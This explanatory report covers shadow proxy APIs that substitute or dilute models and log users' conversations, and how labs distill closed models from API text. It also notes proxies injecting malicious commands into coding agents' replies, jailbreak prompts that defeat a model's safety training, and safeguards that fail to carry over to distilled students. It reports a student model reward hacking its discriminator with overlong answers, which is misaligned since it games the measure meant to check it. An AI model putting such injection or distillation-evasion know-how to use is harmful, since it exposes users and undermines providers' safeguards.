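The operator of a proxy service controls both the text a customer sees and the label that names the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA security research center in Germany, tested how far customers can trust the label. They call these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

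The team tested eight models at each of three popular services. They asked each model questions chosen to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models. The method was right 96 percent of the time in a trial on systems whose models they knew. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed the test. At two of the services, requests for GPT-5 returned answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

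But four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dishonest seller has little reason to make that substitution, so some of these mismatches may be test errors or careless routing by the operator.

In the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on a set of medical exam questions through the official API and about 37 percent through the three proxy services. The identification test still matched the model at all three services to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The services may have changed its settings or the customer's instructions, or something else may have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues said that performance alone could not show the cause.

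For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in the fall on 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked questions that the real models could answer but cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price gave suspiciously different answers, compared with two of the ten that charged that price or more. With so few services, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 service-model combinations had switched between normal and suspicious.

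Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The team could check its account balance at one of them, and that service had charged for the extra tokens. The team excluded services without an English interface and those that took only cryptocurrency, so the results may not hold for the Chinese market. The evidence from China is more anecdotal. A partner in a website that tests proxy services told Wallstreetcn's reporter that about 60 percent of those tested were diluting Claude, but customers presumably test services they already distrust.

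Dilution is a problem for labs too. A lab that buys a million answers from a dishonest proxy may train its model on the output of a cheap Chinese model, possibly the lab's own. Dilution does not inflate Anthropic's counts of exchanges, because requests that the operator diverts to another model never reach Claude.

### The trade in logged conversations

A proxy operator can save everything that passes through its server. Conversations with coding agents are especially useful for training because they can include a real engineering problem, the files involved, the model's attempts and the programmer's corrections.

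Some Chinese developers say that the cheap tokens only attract customers and that the real profit comes from selling these logs. Qian reported the claim but found no proof of systematic sales. The partner in the testing website said that many operators had received offers for their users' data, mostly from third parties who wanted it for distillation. He added that most operators kept no logs because they knew it was illegal to sell them, though operators would have good reason to say this even if it were false.

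In September, Anthropic said that some proxy networks save their customers' exchanges and sell them to labs. According to Anthropic, for example, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Apps or routing services had recorded these conversations when people used them to access Claude.

A lab that buys transcripts this way needs no account and never sends a prompt. The exchanges come from ordinary people asking ordinary questions, so the provider has nothing unusual to detect, and usage limits and bans do not affect the lab. However, the lab cannot choose the questions, and if the proxy was diluting its service, some of the "Claude" answers may have come from another model. Anthropic said SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, which may be how Anthropic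 found out.

Anthropic's other example is MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer. Anthropic said MiniMax had built its own proxy service through a shell company. The shell company does not disclose its connection to MiniMax. It sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax had set up the service to collect training material.

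That inference is plausible but not very strong. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a proxy service has less need to offer them, although some do. A company could also run such a service just to make money, and might well hide its name because reselling breaks the providers' terms. Anthropic did not name the shell company or the vendors that sold to SenseTime, so outsiders cannot check either account.

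### Harm to key owners and users

When someone steals an API key, the provider bills the key's owner for the thief's use. The owner may also appear to be the source of an attack. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who stole AI keys during a series of break-ins used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. People who sell a scan of their face to an account merchant take a similar risk. Qian pointed out that the merchant can reuse the scan to open a bank account in their name.

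*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the operator of a proxy service can see customers' prompts, any files their coding agents open and any passwords in the traffic. A dishonest operator can also alter the replies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 such services by Liu and colleagues, which found that nine inserted malicious commands for the customer's agent to run and 18 misused passwords or keys that passed through them. Wu and colleagues found no inserted commands in 3,332 responses, but their requests were simple and might not have triggered an attack.

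Shared accounts sometimes leak users' data by accident. Wallstreetcn described one customer who found the model offering him files that strangers had uploaded through the same account.

Some users did not know that a second company was receiving their data. Anthropic said that Xiaomi fed its own users' saved sessions into Claude to produce training material. The sessions contained names, contact information and company data from hundreds of people, writing in at least a dozen languages. According to Anthropic, an engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise thought he was using Kimi, but Moonshot was passing his requests to Claude. The requests included internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies.

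## How one model is trained on another model's answers

The methods a lab uses to turn millions of collected exchanges into a better model grew out of a 2015 paper on shrinking neural networks. That paper's method requires the teacher model's output probabilities, which API customers usually do not get, so developers have since found ways to train models on the teacher's text alone.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

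A neural network that recognizes pictures assigns a probability to every possible label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argued that the probabilities of the wrong labels contain much of what the network has learned. For example, the network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model trained only on the correct label, "BMW," gets none of that information.

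If the teacher's scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher gives three labels scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the less likely labels have more influence on the student. At T = 1, they often have almost no influence. For example, the teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the difference would have little effect on the student's training.

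The student converts its own scores at the same temperature into probabilities qᵢ. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss called the cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

If an untrained student gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, its loss against the T = 2 targets is 1.10. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have the minimum loss, 1.02, which comes from the teacher's uncertainty. The difference of 0.08 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that reducing the loss is therefore equivalent to reducing this divergence.

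Each training step changes the student's scores in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ. In this example, the differences are +0.17 for the first label, −0.03 for the second and −0.15 for the third. Training on only the correct label (probabilities of 1, 0 and 0) would lower the second and third scores equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities barely lowers the second score because the second label is a reasonable mistake.

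When the correct labels are also available, Hinton and colleagues recommended adding a second loss for them at T = 1. Softening shrinks the first loss's effect on the scores by a factor of about T², so they multiplied that loss by T² to keep the two in balance.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. They then trained the smaller network without any images of 3s. After they corrected its general tendency to underrate the missing digit, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

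### Training on text alone

A language model makes the same kind of choice before every token, but among many thousands of possible tokens. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can record the probability of every possible token at each position and train the student to match them. An API customer usually cannot, because most frontier models do not expose the underlying scores, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models may also split the same text into different tokens. The student's developer would then have no common list of tokens to compare.

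The customer can instead treat the teacher's text as the correct answer. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for machine translation. Ideally, they wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible translation of a sentence, but there are far too many to count. So they had the teacher produce one very likely translation of each sentence and trained the student on those. For a question x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

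L = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where q is the student's probability for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, so training changes the student most where the teacher's text was least expected.

A teacher model can translate the same sentence in many ways. In Kim and Rush's experiments between English and German, a single likely translation accounted for only about 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability. Even so, training the student model on the teacher's whole translations worked better than training it to match the teacher's probabilities word by word.

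A customer can also estimate the probabilities gradually from text. If the teacher's next-token probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a customer who asks the same question a hundred times will see the most likely token about 67 times. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an American AI company, notes that training on samples leads to the same objective as training on the full probabilities, but with much more noise. A developer with the teacher's parameters could read a one-in-a-million probability directly, while an API customer would need about a million samples to see that token once. This is one reason a lab without access to the probabilities benefits from collecting so many exchanges.

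### From a list of questions to a trained model

Most of the work is choosing what to ask the teacher model. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a data set for reasoning models. They changed one step at a time, produced 31,600 examples with each version, and trained the same seven-billion-parameter student model on each set. They used teachers whose parameters are public, but the same steps would work with text from an API.

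The first step is to find questions. The team tried 27 sources of programming questions, including contest sites and questions written by other models. Across all the tests, student models trained on the best source scored 17 points higher than those trained on the worst. Mixing many sources for variety did not help, and the two best sources together beat a mix of 16. A cheap model then rated the difficulty of the programming questions, and the team kept the hard ones. For math and science, they kept the questions that drew the longest answers from another model.

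Next, the lab sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers. One training example typically consists of the question, the teacher's reasoning trace and its final answer, as in *NaturalThoughts* (2025). Guha and colleagues collected 16 different answers to each question, which gave them far more examples from the same list. Their final data set had 1.2 million examples. A lab could collect that many in about ten hours at the rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators on their busiest day.

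The lab can then remove wrong answers by comparing math results with known solutions, running programs against tests or having another model check the work. However, none of the filters that Guha and colleagues tried gave a significant improvement over keeping every answer, perhaps because a long solution with a wrong result still contains many useful steps.

The choice of teacher matters more. Three students, each trained on a different teacher's answers, scored 84.3, 79.4 and 70.9 percent on a 2024 math competition, according to *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025). But a weaker model can be the better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 beat QwQ by 23 points on one set of exam questions. Song and Zheng describe a similar result from experiments on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. With the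 student's size and training data fixed, stronger teachers improved the student up to a point, then made it worse. One possible reason is that a small student can't imitate a very capable teacher.

The lab first runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the student on the saved answers with the loss given above. It then usually runs reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the student's own attempts at problems. Commonly, the student attempts each problem several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the student learns nothing from that problem. The lab runs SFT first so that the student can solve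 enough problems for RL to work.

The clearest public account of this sequence is for DeepSeek's R1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on a starter set of reasoning examples and then ran RL on problems with checkable answers. It used the resulting model to produce many solutions and kept the correct ones. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples, and it added about 200,000 of other kinds. It fine-tuned on the combined set and finished with more RL. In these accounts, the examples came largely from DeepSeek's own models. A lab with access to a stronger model could use that model's answers at either fine-tuning stage.

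### The teacher as grader and task writer

RL needs problems and a grader, and a lab can get both from the teacher. Grading is easy if a problem has one right answer, but much harder for an essay, a proof or a plan. One solution is a rubric, a list of separate criteria with a weight for each. If attempt i passes criterion k, then vᵢₖ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With weights wₖ, the attempt's reward is

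rᵢ = Σₖ wₖvᵢₖ / Σₖ wₖ

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around such rubrics. One of their teachers was a version of GPT-5.2, which they used through its API. For each problem, they collected four answers from the teacher and eight attempts from the student. The teacher compared the two sets and wrote four to 12 criteria aimed at what the student's attempts lacked. It then checked each attempt against each criterion, without seeing its earlier answers.

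One problem was to find a number n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd. The rubric had five criteria, with weights of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3. One attempt factored the expression correctly and reasoned coherently but never proved that it is always odd. It earned 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another attempt made up a derivation and guessed 337, and it earned 0.23 for giving a definite answer. When the grader gave a single overall score instead, the gap was much smaller, with 0.70 for the first attempt and 0.55 for the invented solution.

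Grading can take more requests than collecting answers. If every check is a separate request, one problem in this setup needs between 37 and 101 requests, compared with 16 in the OpenThoughts pipeline. In February 2026, Anthropic reported rubric-based grading requests that made Claude work as a "reward model", the component that scores attempts in reinforcement learning.

The teacher can also write the problems. For a coding task, it might produce a small program with a bug, a request to fix the bug and a set of tests that pass only if the fix works. Developers call this setup an environment. Once it exists, the student can attempt the task thousands of times, and the tests will score every attempt without further help from the teacher. Banning the lab's accounts at that point would not affect the training. The student may also never be trained on the teacher's solutions, so its answers need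 not resemble the teacher's.

Anthropic said that labs sought tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning in this way. It later said that Chinese labs also used Claude to write solutions and tests, score and filter training data, and clean up reasoning traces they had already collected. One lab reportedly used Claude to rebuild developers' working environments from transcripts and to write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

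Running users' saved conversations through Claude, as Anthropic said Xiaomi did, gives a lab training examples that reflect what its customers want better than an invented list of questions would. If a saved conversation includes the student model's earlier replies, Claude's new reply also shows how to continue from a situation the student created, perhaps by making a mistake.

### On-policy distillation

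Ordinary fine-tuning (SFT) is weak at teaching a student to recover from mistakes. During SFT, the student always predicts the next token of a good answer. In use, it continues its own text, which may already contain an error that the teacher would never have made. The student hasn't been trained on what to do next, so it may drift further off course. Song and Zheng cite a result from research on imitation learning that, in the worst case, the harm from a small error rate grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the harm.

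In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed a general form of the method at Google DeepMind. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab uses, the reward for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 before choosing it. If the teacher would have given that token 0.05, the reward is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.47.

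Thinking Machines Lab shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model's answer treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. Scoring with the teacher's probabilities mainly penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from the earlier tokens. Ordinary RL would have marked the whole attempt wrong without showing where it failed.

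| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback | What the lab needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Every token | Its answers |
| RL with the teacher as grader | Student | One score per attempt | Its judgments, as text |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | Its probabilities for the student's text |

The detailed feedback can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which used each method to improve a fine-tuned model. With RL, the model reached 67.6 percent on a math competition after 17,920 hours of chip time. With on-policy distillation, it reached 74.4 percent after 1,800 hours. The method does not always work, though. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student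 has not already encountered in training.

The standard method requires the teacher to score the student's text throughout training, because that text changes as the student learns. Few API customers have this kind of access. An API that returns probabilities only for the teacher's own answers would not be enough. A developer can easily meet the requirement if the teacher is its own larger model or an open-weight model, as in the Qwen and Thinking Machines experiments.

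Researchers have found substitutes that need only text. Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's answers. The student earned a higher reward when the discriminator rated its answer as more like the teacher's. The two models had to train together, because when the team froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing excessively long answers. Once a lab has the first set of answers, the method needs no more contact with the teacher, so to a provider it would look the same as collecting text for SFT.

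The rubric method is also on-policy, since the teacher grades the student's own attempts. Hong and colleagues compared it with the probability-based method, using an open-weight teacher so that they could run both. Across four math tests, students averaged 45.9 percent with rubrics and 32.8 percent with probabilities. On one test, they found that the teacher often gave higher probability to fluent wrong solutions than to correct ones in an unfamiliar style. The team was testing its own method, on small students and math problems, but the results suggest that a provider cannot prevent on-policy training just by withholding probabilities.

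### Why reasoning traces are worth more than final answers

Suppose a question asks for the price of 24 tickets at $17 each. The final answer is $408. A reasoning trace might show that 20 tickets cost $340, four cost $68, and the total is $408. A student model trained on only the final answer has to produce it in one step, while one trained on the trace learns three easier steps that it can reuse when the numbers change. Writing out the steps also gives a language model more computation to use on the problem, because it does another round of computation for each token.

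*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) compared students trained on full traces, on shortened traces written by another model, and on answers alone. On a mix of math, science, medical and general questions, a nine-billion-parameter student scored 86.2 percent after training on full traces. It scored 83.0 percent with traces cut to about 14 percent of their original length, 81.5 percent with traces cut to about 9 percent, and 78.1 percent with answers alone. These results came from training only a small set of added parameters. When the team trained all of the student's parameters on answers alone, its score fell to 55 percent, and nearly every response ran on until it hit the length limit.

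The gap was far larger in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). On grade-school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 74.9 percent after training on full traces and 6.1 percent after training on answers alone. These problems take several steps, whereas many of the questions Griot and colleagues used are multiple-choice and depend partly on knowledge. Training on answers alone may also have taught the student to skip steps it could otherwise have worked through.

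Training on the teacher's reasoning helps agents too. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites, such as filling in forms. The student completed 41.5 percent of the test tasks when its training examples included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6 percent when they did not. A student trained on a teacher that could think for longer before acting completed only 24.4 percent. The researchers suspected that this teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and left only a summary for the student to learn from.

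Some providers now withhold full traces from customers for this reason. Anthropic said some Chinese labs had still obtained traces of Claude's reasoning that customers do not normally see.

The comparisons with bare answers probably exaggerate how much a provider gains by withholding traces, because an ordinary reply to a hard question often explains the main steps, and a finished program shows how to solve a problem. In Griot and colleagues' results, training on shortened traces closed 40 to 60 percent of the gap between bare answers and full traces. But the models that shortened the traces had instructions to keep the essential steps, and a provider could tell its own model to leave those out.

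## What experiments show a student model gains

The first public attempts to copy ChatGPT, in 2023, produced student models that sounded like it but had gained little knowledge. Since 2025, students trained on long reasoning traces have made large gains in math and programming. In both periods, the results depended heavily on the student's base model (the model before fine-tuning) and on how closely the training examples matched the test.

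### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023 a Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. Similar models followed, including Vicuna, which its developers estimated had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry began to think that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at UC Berkeley tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

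The researchers gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that other people had already put online, so they didn't need the API to build this data set. They then trained students of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of it. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the students' answers as equal or better.

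On tests with right and wrong answers, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. These tests covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. More training data did not help. For example, the team asked ChatGPT and a student model how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong, but a rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the difference.

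Copying a narrow skill worked much better than broad copying. The team gave ChatGPT ten factual questions with answers and had it write 6,000 more of the same kind. A student trained on those improved sharply on that type of question and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Scores also rose steadily with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data, since broad copying would take an enormous and far more varied data set.

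Some labs may now have data on that scale. If the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's spring campaign averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain almost 400 times as many tokens as the largest dataset the Berkeley team used.

### What reasoning traces changed

Student models in 2023 learned mostly from finished answers. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, most of which included reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) directly compares one of these students with a model trained by the main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek trained the same base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps on math, programming and science problems.

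The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt.

| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest math) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled student scored higher on every test, and its leads were largest in the harder math contest and in programming. It had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DeepSeek expected adding RL to improve it substantially. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek cautioned that progress beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

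The same 800,000 examples helped some students far more than others. On AIME 2024, the Qwen students scored 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, 69.7 percent with 14 billion and 72.6 percent with 32 billion. The smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 percent, but lost to it in programming, 16.9 to 32.9, and in science, 33.8 to 49.9. The science test is four-option multiple choice, so guessing would earn about 25 percent. The small student learned contest math without acquiring the broad knowledge of a larger model, which is consistent with the Berkeley results.

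*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with distillation by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting how many problems they solved at least once. RL can make a model more likely to solve a problem on its first try, but in these experiments only distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve at all. A seven-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. These were small models, and much larger RL runs may work differently.

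Base models also improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, and the newer studies mostly tested the kinds of problems their training examples covered. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the gain came from reasoning traces.

### How much a thousand examples can do

A student model may need few traces if they are well chosen. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, mostly in math, and collected a reasoning trace and an answer to each from a Google Gemini model. They removed badly formatted examples, then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long traces.

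Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The student solved eight of the 30 AIME problems before the training and 15 after it. The team then had the software insert the word "Wait" whenever the student was about to end its reasoning, which made it continue. That raised its score to 17, one below its Gemini teacher's.

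When the team picked 1,000 examples at random, or only for variety or length, the results were about 30 percent worse on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over training on the selected 1,000.

The thousand solutions probably taught the student to work longer and check its steps, using knowledge it already had, since so few examples can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. As further evidence, the student improved even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the examples to have the right answer.

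The low number is a bit misleading about how many requests a lab needs, because the team had queried Gemini about all 59,000 questions before choosing. But another lab could run the difficulty filter on its own models first and send the teacher only the questions that pass. More examples or a stronger teacher may still help. DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6 percent on AIME, against 56.7 percent for s1, but it had a better teacher as well as 800 times as many examples.

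### Full, shortened and summarized traces

Student models that act as agents can do worse when trained on truncated reasoning than when trained on none. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, a web agent trained without the teacher's reasoning completed 33.6 percent of its tasks. The rate was 31.0 percent when the researchers included the reasoning but cut off each block after 500 characters, about half the average length, and 26.8 percent when they cut it off after 250. They suspected that the student had learned to stop its own reasoning partway through.

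How a trace is shortened therefore matters. The rewritten traces in Griot and colleagues' experiments still helped, probably because a summary can connect the question to the answer in far fewer words, while a trace that breaks off halfway doesn't connect them.

Longer traces do not always help, though. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), longer traces and larger thinking budgets noticeably lowered student models' scores.

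Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from filtering out wrong answers. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), a study of distillation from teachers that hide their reasoning, later found that students did better when trained on all available examples than when trained only on those with correct final answers. It cites earlier experiments in which deleting or shuffling reasoning steps did more harm than wrong answers. It also cites work by Lippmann and Yang in which students improved when trained on traces that had the style of good reasoning but ended in mistakes, although correct traces helped more.

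The lesson of 2023 was that a student model copying the style of ChatGPT's answers gains only confidence and good formatting. But copying the style of a reasoning trace may help a student solve more problems, because that style includes trying an approach, noticing an error and going back.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Fine-tuning experiments usually compare a handful of models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, looked for a formula to predict the result for any student and teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They pretrained the students to match the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which API customers usually cannot do.

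They measured each model by its loss on real text, where lower is better. For a student with N parameters that learns from D tokens, the predicted loss is

Lₛ = Lₜ + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where Lₜ is the teacher's loss. The part in parentheses shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

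Here L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants the team fitted to its experiments. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

A better teacher has a lower Lₜ, which helps the student, but it also has a higher g, which hurts. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.5 has a student that falls 0.1 short, at 2.6. If the teacher improves to 2.3 and the shortfall grows to 0.2, the student's loss falls to 2.5. If the teacher improves again to 2.2 but the shortfall doubles to 0.4, the student is back at 2.6. Researchers call this worsening of the student as the teacher improves the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the two models learn, not just on their relative sizes.

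Distillation beat ordinary training when the student had limited text or computing. Given enough of either, ordinary training always caught up, though larger students needed more of it. When the total included the computing used to train the teacher, distillation never produced a better student than ordinary training with the same total.

Distillation therefore makes sense for a developer who already has a teacher or also wants one for other purposes. A lab that collects answers from another company's model already has a teacher, because the other company has paid to train it. The precise thresholds probably do not apply to such a lab, which usually fine-tunes an existing model on text. But the capacity gap is consistent with the fine-tuning results in which a weaker teacher produced a better student.

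### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the student reached a lower loss than its teacher. Their formula cannot account for this because it calculates the student's loss by adding to the teacher's, but other researchers have also seen this effect and call it "weak-to-strong generalization."

Examples of students outperforming their teachers are less convincing among reasoning models. Muennighoff and colleagues list Sky-T1, an open model whose developers trained it on 17,000 examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Sky-T1 scored 56.8 percent on the science test and its teacher scored 54.5, a difference of about five questions out of 198. Sky-T1 scored lower than its teacher on both math tests. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored below its teacher, R1, on all four tests in the table above.

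These students, however, were trained only with SFT. A commercial lab can continue with RL, which rewards the model for solving problems rather than for resembling the teacher, or it can combine answers from several teachers. The students' scores are therefore weak evidence of how good a lab's final model can become.

### Dangerous abilities from ordinary data

In September 2026, Anthropic said its own research had found that distillation could bring significant gains in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. It also said a distilled student could help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It reasoned that general reasoning ability affects performance on almost every task. Anthropic published no numbers or methods with the statement.

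Anthropic had given a little more detail the month before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's report, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from real use of its products and tested them on coding, cyberattacks and biology. It counted a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtained roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model showed a real improvement on such tests.

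The 10,000 figure comes from a definition, so it does not establish the smallest number of transcripts that would work. The s1 results make the figure plausible, at least for math. Even the 400,000 requests that Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi would be 40 times that number, though one transcript can contain several exchanges.

The same tests measured the effect of summarizing Claude's reasoning before customers see it. Student models trained on the summarized transcripts gained clearly less in agentic coding and cyberattacks. The results for biology were mixed, possibly because biology questions depend more on facts, which a summary can preserve, than on a long chain of steps.

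Published research supports part of Anthropic's claim about dangerous abilities. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that an open-weight model could become more capable in hazardous chemistry by training on a protected model's harmless-looking answers. The training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. If the two had started at 20 and 70 points on a test, the open-weight model would have risen to 40. The gain was larger when the protected model was stronger and when there was more training data.

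Several members of that team worked at Anthropic. The team also chose its questions with this result in mind, so the study does not show how much a lab would gain by accident from, say, a million programming sessions.

The evidence on how far skills spread beyond the training examples is mixed. The student models in the 2023 Berkeley study did not improve outside the subjects their examples covered. The s1 student model gained almost eight points on PhD-level science questions after training on examples drawn from a mostly mathematical collection, but some of those examples were in science. Neither study tested anything like weapons work, which also requires specialized knowledge that a student model cannot get by reasoning.

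### Whether safeguards carry over

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In September, it made the stronger claim that the safeguards "do not transfer."

Some protections are, almost by definition, ones a student cannot absorb, because providers run them as separate programs that the student has no contact with. These programs check requests and answers for dangerous content. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek's testers used prompts designed to get around safety training, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9 percent of the time on its own and 4.3 percent of the time with an external risk-control system.

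Refusals that a model has learned in training do appear in its output, so a student trained on enough of them would presumably learn to refuse too. But a lab that asks for help with software will receive few refusals, and it has a strong incentive to delete the ones it gets.

A student could conceivably pick up its teacher's caution even from data unrelated to it. Researchers, including some in a fellowship program run by Anthropic, found that other traits can pass to a student this way. When a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. But this happened only when both had the same base model. Claude and a Chinese lab's model presumably have different base models, so Claude's programming answers are unlikely to pass on its reluctance to discuss weapons.

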